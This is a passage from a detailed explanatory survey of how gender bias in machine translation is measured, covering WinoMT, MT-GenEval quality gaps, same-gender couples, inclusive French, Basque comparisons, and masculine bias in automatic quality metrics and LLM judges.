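| English source and Italian translation | TowerLLM | mBART |
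|---|---|---|
| Man translated as a man | 173 | 165 |
| Man translated as a woman | 0 | 2 |
| Woman translated as a woman | 104 | 88 |
| Woman translated as a man | 8 | 25 |
| Gender open, translated as masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Gender open, translated as feminine | 35 | 29 |

TowerLLM, a version of TowerInstruct, translated 7% of the women in these cases as men, and mBART did so for 22%. On WinoMT, both models failed to produce a correct feminine form for about half of the women. The figures are not directly comparable, because the *ConGA* table leaves out people for whom the Italian showed no gender. Still, WinoMT seems to exaggerate how often translation systems ignore a stated gender in ordinary text. The masculine default remained strong when the gender was open, with masculine forms in 86% and 88% of cases.

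These results also show a weakness of F1 scores. TowerLLM's F1 was 38.3 for men and 41.3 for women, which gives a ΔG of −3, as if the system favoured women. When the researchers calculated precision, they counted masculine forms for people of unknown gender as incorrect. TowerLLM produced so many of these that its F1 for men fell below its F1 for women. A strong masculine default can therefore raise or lower ΔG, depending on how many people of unknown gender the test includes.

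These tests don't cover the strongest current models. Llama2 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, and later models may do better.

### Same-gender couples and less-studied languages

Comparing women with men can miss harm to other groups. The Spanish sentence *La abogada besó a su esposa* means "The lawyer kissed her wife". *Su* can mean either "his" or "her", but *la abogada* shows that the lawyer is a woman. Translating *su* as "his" turns a relationship between two women into one between a man and a woman.

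Stewart and Mihalcea (2024), in *Whose wife is it anyway?*, tested three commercial translators on up to 3,000 such sentences in each of French, Italian and Spanish. The best, Amazon's, chose the right pronoun for 100% of different-gender couples but only 51% of same-gender ones. Results also varied by occupation, from 15% for judges to 66% for athletes. The translators did much worse with "husband" and "wife" than with "fiancé" and "fiancée".

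The mistakes affected men with husbands even more than women with wives. A masculine default can't explain this, since the translators often wrote "her husband" when the source described a man. ΔG would largely fail to detect the problem, because the translators changed the gender of both men and women in same-gender couples.

Stewart and Mihalcea say that such translations do harm by reinforcing the idea that couples should consist of a man and a woman. Their measure fits this claim well because it compares the same jobs and situations with only the genders changed. They also say the mistakes may disenfranchise people in same-gender relationships, but showing this would require evidence from those people. One complication is that some women use masculine job titles, so *el abogado* with a boyfriend is not always a man.

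In *MiTTenS*, Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues (2024) looked for gender errors in 26 languages, including some with little text online, such as Lingala and Oromo. For translation into English, they used passages that mention only one person of known gender, so a program could check the English pronouns. The seven systems they tested in December 2023 were right 93% to 99% of the time overall, but all did worse with "she" than with "he".

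Results for some languages and types of sentence were much worse than the averages. GPT-4 was right 99% of the time overall but 67% of the time in its weakest group, which was in Lingala. Spanish passages that reveal the gender late were also difficult. In *Vino de inmediato cuando se enteró. Es una buena médica*, only the last three words show that the person who came is a woman, but an English translation has to begin with "She". The worst scores are all simple fractions such as 1/7 or 2/3, which suggests that some groups had only a few sentences.

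Robinson and colleagues called these mistakes "misgendering" in earlier drafts but changed the term to "gender mistranslation" after comments from reviewers. They agreed that "misgendering" is most meaningful for transgender and non-binary people. Their passages include only "he" and "she", and they warn against using the dataset to measure harm to non-binary people. The new term refers to the translation errors they tested for, not to how those errors affect people.

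### The rest of the sentence

WinoMT's templates make it easy to compare translators, but they cover a narrow part of the problem because almost every sentence depends on someone's occupation. "I was born in Mumbai" mentions no occupation, so a translator could get a perfect score on WinoMT and still write the masculine *sono nato* for a woman. Public tests can also end up in the training text of language models, which may then score well without translating other sentences any better.

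Non-binary people are almost entirely missing from these tests. WinoMT has 240 sentences with a neutral pronoun, but ΔG and ΔS exclude them. Attanasio and colleagues could find the occupation in 173 of Flan-T5's Spanish translations of these sentences. The model used a masculine form in 54% of those and a feminine form in 9%, and the programs couldn't identify the gender in the rest.

Even for women and men, the programs check only the noun and sometimes its article. After Flan-T5 received the chosen examples, one of its successes was *La mecánica resolvió el problema para el editor y le cobrara mil dólares*. The mechanic is correctly a woman, but *cobrara* is the wrong verb form. A translator can also be better at gender but worse overall. In tests by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, M2M100 was slightly more accurate than OPUS-MT on gender in Spanish, at 71% against 68%, but scored 13 points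 lower on COMET.

A translation can have the correct gender and still reflect a stereotype. In Kappl's test, "teacher" became *maestra* in Spanish for women and *profesor* for men. Both count as correct because they have the right gender. But a *maestra* usually teaches in a primary school, while a *profesor* may teach at a university.

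## Measuring the quality gap between feminine and masculine versions

Researchers can use Amazon's test set MT-GenEval to compare the quality of the rest of a translation as well as its gender accuracy. In 2022, Currey and colleagues found that three commercial translation systems scored on average 9.6 BLEU points higher on masculine versions of sentences than on feminine ones. This large gap doesn't by itself show that the feminine translations were worse in other ways, because BLEU also penalises wrong gender endings.

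### Making the sentence pairs

MT-GenEval covers translation from English into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Its sentences come from English Wikipedia, which makes them more varied than WinoMT's templates. A program searched for gendered words. Annotators then kept a passage only if it stated the gender of at least one person, mentioned nobody of another gender and contained no first names, from which a translator might have guessed the gender.

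The annotators then swapped every gendered word to create the other version. The main test has 300 such pairs, and another 2,400 sentences are available for developing systems.

Professional translators wrote the reference translation for each original sentence from scratch. They produced the reference for the altered version by post-editing, which normally means correcting a machine translation, and they could see both English versions as they worked. According to Currey and colleagues, this removed differences between the two references that were unrelated to gender.

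A separate set of 1,100 sentences tests whether translation systems use context. Each sentence mentions one person by occupation, and only an earlier sentence reveals the person's gender. Half of the people are women and half are men. For example, one passage says that "she" continued her career at a factory and then calls Hasanova "the chief brigadier", so the Italian should be *la brigadiera capo*, not *il brigadiere capo*.

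### The accuracy rule

To score gender automatically, Currey and colleagues compare the words in a translation with those in the two references. For a sentence about a woman, a program lists the words that appear only in the masculine reference:

U = W_con \ W_ref,

where W_con is the set of words in the reference with the wrong gender and W_ref is the set in the correct one. The translation is wrong if it contains any word in U. In the French sentence about the woman educated by dour nuns, U contains *il*, *éduqué*, *traumatisé* and *moines* (monks). As in Minimal Pair Accuracy, a pair counts as correct only if both translations pass.

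The rule misses wrong endings on words that the reference doesn't use. For example, a translation with the masculine *instruit* ("educated") in place of *éduquée* would pass. The rule can also fail a good translation, for instance if *il* refers to something other than the person.

The rule matched professional translators' judgements fairly well on the context sentences, with F-scores of 0.80 to 0.89. The researchers couldn't check it on the pairs because the human judges agreed with each other too little. García Gilabert, Escolano and colleagues (2024) include both sets of sentences in *MT-LENS*, a toolkit for testing machine translation, and describe them as measures of accuracy.

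### Results for three commercial translators

The quality gap uses the pairs too, but compares BLEU scores:

Δqual = BLEU(male) − BLEU(female).

A positive number means that the masculine translations are closer to their references. Currey and colleagues tested three unnamed commercial systems, and the table shows the range across them for each language. Human judges, not the automatic rule, assessed accuracy on the context sentences.

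| Language | Quality gap, in BLEU points | Correct gender from context |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.2 to 0.4 | 50.5% to 51.5% |
| Hindi | 6.0 to 7.5 | 59.7% to 61.3% |
| Italian | 9.0 to 9.2 | 54.9% to 55.9% |
| French | 9.2 to 11.0 | 55.9% to 56.2% |
| Spanish | 11.0 to 11.3 | 57.0% to 58.5% |
| German | 12.3 to 13.0 | 51.3% to 54.0% |
| Portuguese | 12.3 to 13.2 | 50.9% to 52.7% |
| Russian | 12.9 to 15.3 | 56.9% to 57.7% |

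The average of 9.6 includes Arabic, where there was almost no gap. Without Arabic it is about 11.

The accuracy figures are hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The judges, who didn't know which translations were human, accepted 91% to 98% of the references. The results are less certain for French, Hindi and Russian, where the two judges often disagreed about the references, so the researchers used the ratings of the judge who had accepted more of them.

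Currey and colleagues suspected that the gap reflected more than gender errors. A native German speaker examined the 50 sentences with the largest and smallest gaps in German. Most had real quality differences in parts unrelated to gender, even though the English there was identical. The differences were also much larger in sentences where the masculine version was better.

In the published example, the English is "I wanted my mother back", with "father" in the masculine version. The German translation of the feminine version is *weil ich meine Mutter pflegte*, "because I was caring for my mother". The translation of the masculine version is *weil ich meinen Vater wollte*, "because I wanted my father", which leaves out "back" but is much closer to the English. Both translations have the correct gender, so both would count as correct under the accuracy rule.

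This example comes from one of the team's research models, not a commercial system. The mistake may reflect an association between mothers and care, but one sentence isn't enough to tell. If it does, it is a kind of stereotyping that gender accuracy can't detect.

The German check supports the claim that a translation system can handle the rest of a sentence worse when the sentence is about a woman. But one person looked at a few extreme cases, and the researchers give no counts, so the check doesn't show how much of the average gap comes from such mistakes.

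### How wrong endings lower BLEU

Wrong endings alone can produce a large gap. Suppose the French reference is *Elle a été éduquée et irrémédiablement traumatisée par des religieuses austères.* With the full stop it has 12 units. A translator gets every word right but writes *éduqué* and *traumatisé*, as if for a man. For a translation as long as its reference,

BLEU = 100 × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

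where p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. The two wrong endings break every sequence that contains them, so

BLEU = 100 × (10/12 × 7/11 × 4/10 × 2/9)^(1/4) ≈ 46.6.

If the masculine translation is perfect, it scores 100 and the gap is 53.4 points, although no other word is wrong. Other changes to the feminine translation have these effects:

| Change to the feminine translation | Is it a mistake? | BLEU |
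|---|---|---|
| *éduqué* and *traumatisé* for *éduquée* and *traumatisée* | Yes, both endings are masculine | 46.6 |
| *instruite* and *marquée* for the same words | No, these mean "educated" and "scarred" | 46.6 |
| *nonnes* for *religieuses* | No, both mean "nuns" | 76.9 |
| *joyeuses* for *austères* | Yes, the nuns are now cheerful | 82.7 |

BLEU can't distinguish a translation with two wrong endings from one with two good synonyms. It penalises translating "nuns" as *nonnes*, a valid synonym, more than mistranslating "dour" as "cheerful". Synonyms could also affect the feminine and masculine scores differently. French has several common words for nuns, but monks are usually *moines*, so a good translation of the feminine version is more likely to differ from its reference.

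Each wrong ending lowers the score less in longer sentences. If a translator scores 50 on masculine sentences of 20 words, one wrong ending in the middle of every feminine sentence would lower its score to about 43, assuming that the endings are as likely to fall in matching passages as elsewhere. At that rate, a 13-point gap, as in German, would require nearly two wrong endings in every feminine sentence.

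Systems translating into German probably didn't make that many gender errors. In an annual translation competition, *Test Suites Task* (2023) measured the gender accuracy of 11 English-to-German systems on sentences from TED talks. When the English stated the gender, the systems were slightly more accurate for women than for men. When it didn't, they were almost perfect on masculine forms, but one produced the required feminine form only 11% of the time. MT-GenEval's pairs always state the gender, so the first result is the relevant one. The competition came a year later and used different sentences, but its results make it unlikely that wrong endings explain the whole German gap.

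### Separating gender errors from other mistakes

For the commercial systems, Currey and colleagues report only the gaps, not the BLEU scores for each gender or the accuracy on the pairs, so readers can't calculate how much of each gap comes from translations with the wrong gender.

With the translations, a researcher could separate the two most simply by calculating the gap only for pairs in which both translations have the right gender. Any remaining gap would come from something other than wrong gender, although these pairs may also be easier to translate. The researcher could also score each translation against both references. Because the references differ only in gendered words, *éduqué* would then match the masculine reference, and most of the penalty for the wrong ending would disappear. Or the researcher could have a translator correct the endings by hand and then recalculate the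 score, which would work even when the system had used a synonym.

Replacing BLEU with a neural score such as COMET wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *FairQE* (2026) found that related scores that work without a reference translation tend to favour masculine translations even when the source doesn't specify gender.

Research models trained by Currey and colleagues show that gender accuracy and the quality gap can change independently. The team trained a basic model on public data and compared it with three variants. The first was also trained on passages of more than one sentence, so that it could use context. The second was also trained on extra sentences that a program had selected for their gendered words, and the third on both kinds of added data.

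| Training | German pairs correct | German gap | French pairs correct | French gap | Russian pairs correct | Russian gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 71.0% | −0.2 | 63.0% | 0.5 | 79.7% | 0.7 |
| With context | 71.0% | 0.6 | 63.0% | 1.0 | 80.7% | 1.0 |
| Gender-filtered | 70.3% | 0.9 | 72.0% | 0.6 | 87.0% | 1.0 |
| Both | 76.0% | 0.4 | 75.3% | 0.7 | 91.0% | 1.0 |

The gender-filtered data made the French and Russian models much more accurate, but none of the quality gaps got smaller. The basic German model got at least one gender wrong in 29% of pairs but had almost no quality gap.

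These models probably had small gaps because they translated poorly. Their BLEU scores were between 7 and 15, so their translations shared few long word sequences with the references, and wrong gender endings could lower the scores only slightly. A small gap may mean that a system is equally bad for both genders. The commercial systems' gaps are also hard to compare with each other because the size of a gap depends on the overall score, and 10 points is a much larger share of 30 than of 60.

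On the context sentences, gender-filtered training alone slightly lowered accuracy, from 66.7% to 65.5% in German. Currey and colleagues suggest that this drop may be an improvement. A model that sees one sentence at a time can only guess the gender, but it can score above 50% by using words that tend to occur with one gender, so a lower score could mean that it relies less on stereotypes. With both kinds of training data, accuracy rose to 77.1%.

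### Doubts about the references and the Arabic result

If wrong endings caused most of the gap, it should be large in Arabic, which has many gendered forms. Currey and colleagues counted the distinct gendered phrases in their development data for four of the languages. Arabic had the most (3,890) and German the fewest (1,091), yet the gap was almost zero in Arabic and about 13 points in German. The researchers note this but don't explain it. Low overall scores could hide a gap in Arabic, as they may have done for the research models, but this is a guess without the overall scores for Arabic.

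The three systems also had very similar gaps within each language, from 9.0 to 9.2 points in Italian and from 11.0 to 11.3 in Spanish. The systems may have learned the same bias from similar data, but the gaps would also be similar if something in the test itself favoured the masculine versions.

Post-editing is one possible cause of the gap. If translators made the second reference by correcting a machine translation, it would probably resemble the output of commercial systems and raise their scores. This would favour the masculine versions if most of the original sentences were about women. It could also explain why the weaker research models had almost no gap. However, the translators may instead have edited the first human reference, which would fit the researchers' statement that the two references differ only in gender. That would not favour either version.

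The originals could also matter because commercial systems may have been trained on Wikipedia. If most originals were about men, the training data might have included more of the masculine sentences than the feminine ones. Currey and colleagues mention that the training data might include Wikipedia but don't report how many originals were about each gender. Measuring the gap separately for sentences that were originally feminine and those that were originally masculine would test both explanations.

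The altered sentences also aren't always exact counterparts of the originals. One annotator changed a woman who "trained as a nurse" into a man who trained as a "male nurse", although the instructions forbade this. These problems make the size of the average gap uncertain, but they don't account for the German speaker's findings, which came from reading the translations.

### What harm the gap could show

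By the standard of the 2020 survey, Currey and colleagues give an incomplete account of the harm, because they don't explain whom lower quality hurts or why it is wrong. Their test sentences suggest a more complete argument. If a website translated Wikipedia automatically and made more mistakes in the biographies of women, its readers would learn less about women than about men, or be misinformed about women more often. The published accounts of these women's lives would also be less accurate. Someone could call this unfair because an encyclopaedia should treat its subjects equally. Δqual is relevant because it compares translations of the same content about women and men.

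Δqual would still be weak evidence on its own. The claim is about false or missing information, whereas BLEU also penalises synonyms and does not distinguish a wrong word ending from a factual error. A better measure would be the number of serious errors readers find in each version, with gender errors counted separately. Δqual is even less suitable for a claim about users' extra work, because differences in BLEU correspond poorly to the effort people put into corrections.

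### One translation and two references

Some later comparisons measure the masculine default, though their results look like quality gaps. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2023) used 325 English sentences, such as "I have friends who are orphans", built from three templates. It paired them with human translations into 50 languages, with separate masculine and feminine versions where a language needs them. The sentences describe people by age, religion, disability and many other traits, so the test doesn't depend on occupations.

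The Meta researchers translated the English with the company's NLLB model and compared each translation with the masculine and feminine references. They scored the translations with spBLEU, a form of BLEU that splits words into pieces so that it works in many languages. Across 26 languages, the scores were more than 8 points higher with the masculine reference. The difference was 26.4 points in Arabic and 22.6 in Spanish.

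Each sentence here has only one translation, so that translation can't be better for men than for women. A Spanish sentence about *amigos* matches the masculine reference but not the feminine one, although both references are correct. Costa-jussà and colleagues also point out that *amigos* is the traditional form for a mixed group, so some masculine translations may not refer only to men. The large Arabic difference makes the near-zero gap in MT-GenEval more puzzling, but the tests aren't equivalent, because MT-GenEval's sentences state the gender.

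Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, corrected for another problem, which is that some sentences have the same translation whatever the speaker's gender. "I am a wealthy person" is always *Soy una persona rica* in Spanish, because *rica* agrees with the feminine noun *persona*. They therefore limited the gender test to 12,628 sentences about veterans and kids, which have both masculine and feminine translations. NLLB's output still scored 12.2 points higher against the masculine references than the feminine ones on chrF, a metric that compares short sequences of letters. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) reports differences of about 10 points for translation from spoken English into Catalan, Slovak and Spanish.

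Much of this difference disappears when a system provides both versions. In *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues (2023) gave Llama 2 eight example English sentences, each with a masculine and a feminine translation, then asked it to produce both versions. NLLB, which gave a single translation, scored 40.1 against masculine references and 28.7 against feminine ones. Llama 2's feminine translations scored more than 10 points higher than NLLB's translations against the feminine references. The low feminine scores therefore came mainly from the choice of gender rather than an inability to produce good feminine sentences.

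Sánchez and colleagues also requested feminine and masculine versions of ordinary sentences from a general test set, which has one reference translation per sentence. The feminine versions scored 1.4 BLEU points lower on average. This gap doesn't measure how well translation serves women either, because requesting a feminine version can introduce feminine forms where the reference is correctly masculine.

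*Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of stating each person's gender in the prompt, for example "for the librarian, use she/her". The tests used MT-GenEval's context sentences in Spanish, French and Italian. Without the instruction, Llama 2 was right at least 97% of the time for men but only 50% to 68% for women. Adding it raised accuracy for women to between 62% and 79% and slightly raised BLEU.

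In the same test, a gain in gender accuracy came with lower translation quality. A training method designed to reduce gender errors raised NLLB's accuracy for women from 52% to 91% in Italian, but its BLEU score fell from 29.0 to 22.7, so measuring accuracy alone would miss the damage to the rest of the sentence.

### Feminine and masculine sources with one English reference

Translating into English isolates other mistakes better, because English needs few gendered forms. Costa-jussà and colleagues used NLLB to translate the masculine and feminine human translations of their sentences back into English, where both versions have the same reference. Translations from the masculine versions scored 3.8 spBLEU points higher on average, with differences of 24 points for Arabic, 14.9 for Latvian and 13.4 for Swedish. German, Dutch, Czech, Thai and Lithuanian had no gap or one that slightly favoured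 the feminine.

The Spanish sentences *Tengo amigos huérfanos* and *Tengo amigas huérfanas* both mean "I have friends who are orphans". NLLB translated the masculine version correctly but turned the feminine version into "I have friends who are widows". A masculine default can't explain this mistake, because the translation keeps the friends female but changes whom they lost from parents to spouses.

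Costa-jussà and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it may not be typical. Still, the average gap is better evidence than Δqual that a system can translate the content of feminine sentences worse. Tan and colleagues found a similar gap of 3.9 chrF points on their larger set. The gap varied widely by topic and reached 17.7 points for descriptions of nationality. Both studies test NLLB on short, sometimes unnatural template sentences, so they don't show how often this happens with other systems or in ordinary text.

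### A third version for non-binary people

*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) compares masculine, feminine and inclusive French references for each sentence, using 2,418 English–French pairs that cover 62 occupations. For a dietitian, these are *diététicien*, *diététicienne* and *diététicien.ne*. The inclusive versions also use newer words such as *iel*, a gender-neutral singular pronoun. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 drafted the French sentences under human supervision, and GPT-4o translated them into English for a person to check.

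The researchers tested four open models, from Gemma2 with 2 billion parameters to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. All four scored highest on the masculine versions and lowest on the inclusive ones. The table gives the average BLEU scores.

| English source | Feminine | Masculine | Inclusive | Masculine minus feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender open | 38.5 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 4.8 |
| Gender stated near the occupation | 45.0 | 47.5 | 33.7 | 2.5 |
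| Gender stated further away | 52.0 | 53.2 | 47.5 | 1.2 |
| All sentences | 44.2 | 47.2 | 38.4 | 3.0 |

The overall gap of 3 points combines two problems. When the English leaves the gender open, it is the same for all three versions, so the gap in those sentences reflects only the models' preference for masculine forms. Without those sentences, the overall gap falls to about 2 points, which still includes both wrong endings and other mistakes. The gap is smallest for long sentences, partly because one wrong ending matters less in them.

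Stereotypes about jobs don't fully explain the gap either. The gap was 1.1 points for occupations in which most workers are women and 3.6 for those in which most are men, but it was largest, at 4.8, for balanced occupations. This suggests a general preference for masculine forms.

Jourdan and colleagues also tried prompts that told the models to avoid gender bias or explained inclusive French. They write that these prompts narrowed the gap between women and men because masculine scores fell further. Narrowing the gap this way doesn't give women better translations, and it happened consistently only for Gemma2. With the prompt against bias, Llama 3.3's BLEU score fell from 55.9 to 50.4 on masculine versions and from 51.4 to 45.0 on feminine ones, so the gap grew.

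The models rarely used inclusive French. Of 806 translations that needed it, at most 5 contained an inclusive form with the ordinary prompt, and at most 86 with the most detailed prompt. The translations also got the meaning of the English wrong. Gemma2 usually translated singular "they" as *ils*, the masculine plural, so the French refers to a group instead of one non-binary person.

These counts are stronger evidence of harm than the inclusive BLEU scores. French has no single standard for inclusive writing, and a translation can avoid gender by leaving out the pronoun or rephrasing. Such a translation would score lower on BLEU because it differs from the reference. By contrast, turning one person into several is a clear mistake, and having no form for a non-binary person is under-representation.

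### Recent models translating into Basque

Basque has no grammatical gender, so a translation into it can't have the wrong gender endings. Murillo and colleagues used this to compare how well the 15 systems from their audit translate masculine and feminine versions of the same sentences. They took 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences from a general test set and wrote both versions, changing names where necessary. They also adapted the Basque references by hand.

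The table shows some of the differences in chrF++, a score based on short sequences of letters and words. A positive number means the masculine version scored higher, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| System | From Spanish | From English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −1.08* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | −0.24 | −0.59 |
| Google Translate | 0.26 | 0.01 |
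| NLLB | −0.49 | −1.50* |
| Batua, a Basque service | 0.43* | −1.00 |

GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek did slightly better on the feminine versions, though only Claude's result when translating from English was significant. Murillo and colleagues also used TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. On that measure, Google Translate and Batua did significantly better on masculine sentences when translating from Spanish. In all, five of the 60 comparisons were significant, three favouring the masculine and two the feminine. Chance alone would produce about three even if no system had a gap.

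The result suggests that recent models don't have the large gaps found in MT-GenEval when gender endings play no part. It doesn't show whether these models still have a gap in French or Russian, where they have to choose the endings. The English set is also too small to detect slight differences, as even Batua's one-point gap was not significant.

Some of the differences involved the generic masculine. Spanish uses *los parisinos* for Parisians in general, while *las parisinas* refers only to women. With NLLB and two Basque services, Itzuli and Elia, masculine versions had a larger quality advantage in sentences with such generic forms than in other sentences. Murillo and colleagues suggest that this is because generic masculine forms are more common in Spanish text.

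## Whether automatic quality scores favour masculine translations

BLEU only counts matching words, so it favours neither gender. Many newer metrics are neural networks or language models, which can learn a masculine default from human ratings and ordinary text. If a metric gives lower scores to correct feminine translations, part of any quality gap it shows between women and men comes from the metric. Developers also use these metrics to select training data and choose between translations, so the bias can spread to translation systems.

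### Scoring without a reference translation

Quality estimation means scoring a translation against its source text, without the human reference translation that BLEU needs. COMETKiwi, a neural network related to COMET, is trained on human ratings to do this. Researchers can also ask a language model such as GPT-4o to rate a translation from 0 to 100.

Scoring without a reference translation has an advantage when the source leaves gender open. "I was born in Mumbai" can be *sono nato* or *sono nata* in Italian, but a reference contains only one of them, so the other loses points. COMET also uses the source, but Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, showed that it relies far more on the reference. For good English-to-Spanish translations, the average score fell from 0.87 to 0.81 when they swapped in an unrelated source, and to 0.41 when they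 swapped in an unrelated reference.

References can also contain a machine's choice of gender. The references in WMT (2026), an annual translation competition, are all machine translations that either people have corrected or a program has selected and reviewed.

### When the source leaves gender open

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 quality estimation metrics on pairs of human translations that differ only in gendered words. Seven were neural networks from the COMET family and Google's MetricX family. The other four were language models: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

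One test used MT-GenEval's context sentences without the earlier sentence that reveals the person's gender. The masculine and feminine translations were then equally correct, so the feminine score divided by the masculine score should have been 1. For most metrics and languages, this ratio was significantly lower. Among the neural metrics, only the two MetricX versions showed no significant difference, and only in German. Larger versions of COMETKiwi favoured the masculine translations more strongly than smaller ones.

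*FairQE* repeated the test with some newer metrics, including GPT-4.1-mini as a judge. The table gives the feminine score divided by the masculine score.

| Metric | Spanish | French | Italian | Arabic | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi 22 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| COMETKiwi 23 XL | 0.940 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.984 |
| MetricX 24 XL | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
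| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.974 |

Most of the differences are small, but COMETKiwi 23 XL scored the feminine French translations almost 10% lower. The Spanish, French and Italian sentences come from a different dataset from the others, so the table doesn't show that the bias is stronger in those languages.

Both studies also compared gendered translations with neutral ones, and most metrics scored the neutral ones lower. This evidence is less clear, because a neutral translation often needs different phrasing, which may affect the score too.

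Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025), in *GAMBIT+*, studied how the preference varies by occupation. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write masculine and feminine translations of 8,771 texts that leave a worker's gender open. The texts were in English, Finnish and Turkish, and the translations were in 11 languages with grammatical gender. Ten metrics from the 2025 WMT competition all gave the masculine and feminine versions significantly different scores.

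Filandrianos and colleagues list the ten jobs for which the metrics favoured the masculine most, such as ships' engineer and plumber, and the ten for which they favoured the feminine most, such as fashion model and midwife. Across these 20 jobs, every metric's largest preference for the masculine was bigger than its largest preference for the feminine.

MetricX-25-QE's scores mostly matched stereotypes. It favoured the masculine by 21% to 36% of its score range for the first ten jobs and the feminine by 11% to 28% for the other ten. Polycand-2 favoured the masculine by 11% to 16% for the first ten and scored the two genders nearly equally for the rest, so its scores reflected both stereotypes and a general bias towards the masculine.

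These percentages are reliable only for comparing jobs under the same metric. Filandrianos and colleagues divided each difference by the range of scores they observed. For the metric UvA-MT, the average difference was 104% of that range, which is impossible if the range covers every individual score.

UvA-MT may also explain why Filandrianos and colleagues found larger average differences with English sources than with Finnish or Turkish ones for ten of the 11 target languages, and much larger differences for seven of them. UvA-MT had the largest differences and scored only translations from English, so it raised only the English averages. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest instead that the differences were larger because English marks gender more.

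### When the source states the gender

If the source identifies a professor as a woman, the feminine translation should score higher. Zaranis and colleagues counted an error whenever the translation with the wrong gender scored higher or the two translations tied. They ran this test on MT-GenEval's counterfactual pairs, which state the gender in the sentence itself, and on its context sentences, this time with the earlier sentence included. For the neural metrics, the table shows the version of the context test that also included a machine translation of the earlier sentence.

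| Metric | Errors on pairs | Error rate for women ÷ men, pairs | Correct feminine score ÷ correct masculine score, pairs | Errors for men, context | Errors for women, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 | 0.997 | 10% | 28% |
| COMETKiwi 23 XL | 9% | 1.18 | 1.001 | 9% | 24% |
| COMETKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 1.003 | 8% | 19% |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 | 0.988 | 9% | 37% |
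| xCOMET XXL | 8% | 1.32 | 0.995 | 9% | 30% |
| MetricX 23 L | 31% | 1.25 | 0.998 | 28% | 39% |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 1.000 | 24% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 1.16 | 0.995 | 38% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 1.36 | 1.000 | 31% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1.13 | 1.000 | 79% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 | 1.001 | 24% | 61% |

The score ratios, which matter most for measuring quality gaps, are all close to 1, so when the sentence itself states the gender, these metrics score correct feminine translations almost as highly as correct masculine ones. The ratios vary more by language, from 0.975 for xCOMET XL in Spanish to 1.025 for COMETKiwi 23 XXL in Arabic.

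Most metrics still made more errors about women, especially when the gender was only in the earlier sentence. Zaranis and colleagues report that COMETKiwi 22 made 6.68 times as many errors about women as about men in this test. But that figure is the average of eight ratios, one for each language. The overall error rates, 28% for women and 10% for men, give a ratio of 2.8. The result also depends on how researchers add the context. When they left out the machine translation of the earlier sentence, COMETKiwi 22 made more errors about men.

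Most of the language models' errors in the context test were ties. The models usually gave scores of 85, 90, 95 or 100, which are too coarse to reflect one wrong ending. GPT-4o had an error rate of 44%, but 38% of its answers were ties, so it scored the wrong gender higher in only about 6% of cases. However, its ties were more common when the wrong form was masculine. It marked down a feminine form for a man 76% of the time, but a masculine form for a woman only 39% of the time.

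If only a speaker's voice suggests their gender, current metrics can't check whether the translation uses the right gender. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used English recordings whose French, Spanish and Italian translations depend on the speaker's gender. COMETKiwi, which uses a transcript instead of the recording, scored the version with the correct gender higher in 55% to 62% of pairs. Metrics with access to the recording did no better, and a language model gave most pairs identical scores. A metric that used the voice would have to infer gender from how someone sounds, which could be wrong.

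### Language models as judges of gender

Researchers also use language models to identify the gender in a translation, without rating its quality. To test this, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, translated 510 English sentences into four languages and labelled each job title in the translations as feminine, masculine, neutral or an error. They then had GPT-4o label the same job titles. The table shows how well the labels agreed, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

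| Translation system | Greek | German | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Google Translate | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| EuroLLM | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

Agreement was worst in Dutch because GPT-4o labelled most job titles masculine, while the researchers labelled them neutral, following a dictionary that lists them as suitable for anyone. The difference is partly about how to define neutral, but it would greatly change the result of an audit. GPT-4o's labels would show a strong masculine default in Dutch translations, whereas the human labels show mostly neutral forms.

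GPT-4o also rarely labelled anything an error, which probably lowered agreement on EuroLLM's faulty translations. The problem may be specific to this model and prompt, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified gender almost perfectly in the check that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues ran for their French and Greek audit.

### Filtering and choosing translations

Developers often remove low-scoring translations from training data. Zaranis and colleagues applied a typical cut-off of 0.8 to COMETKiwi 23 XXL's scores for Italian translations of sentences that don't specify gender. This kept 75% of the masculine versions but only 63% of the feminine ones. Data that started with equal numbers would end up with 84 feminine translations for every 100 masculine ones. This result covers only one metric and one language, and they didn't train a translator on the filtered data to see whether it would default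 to masculine forms more often.

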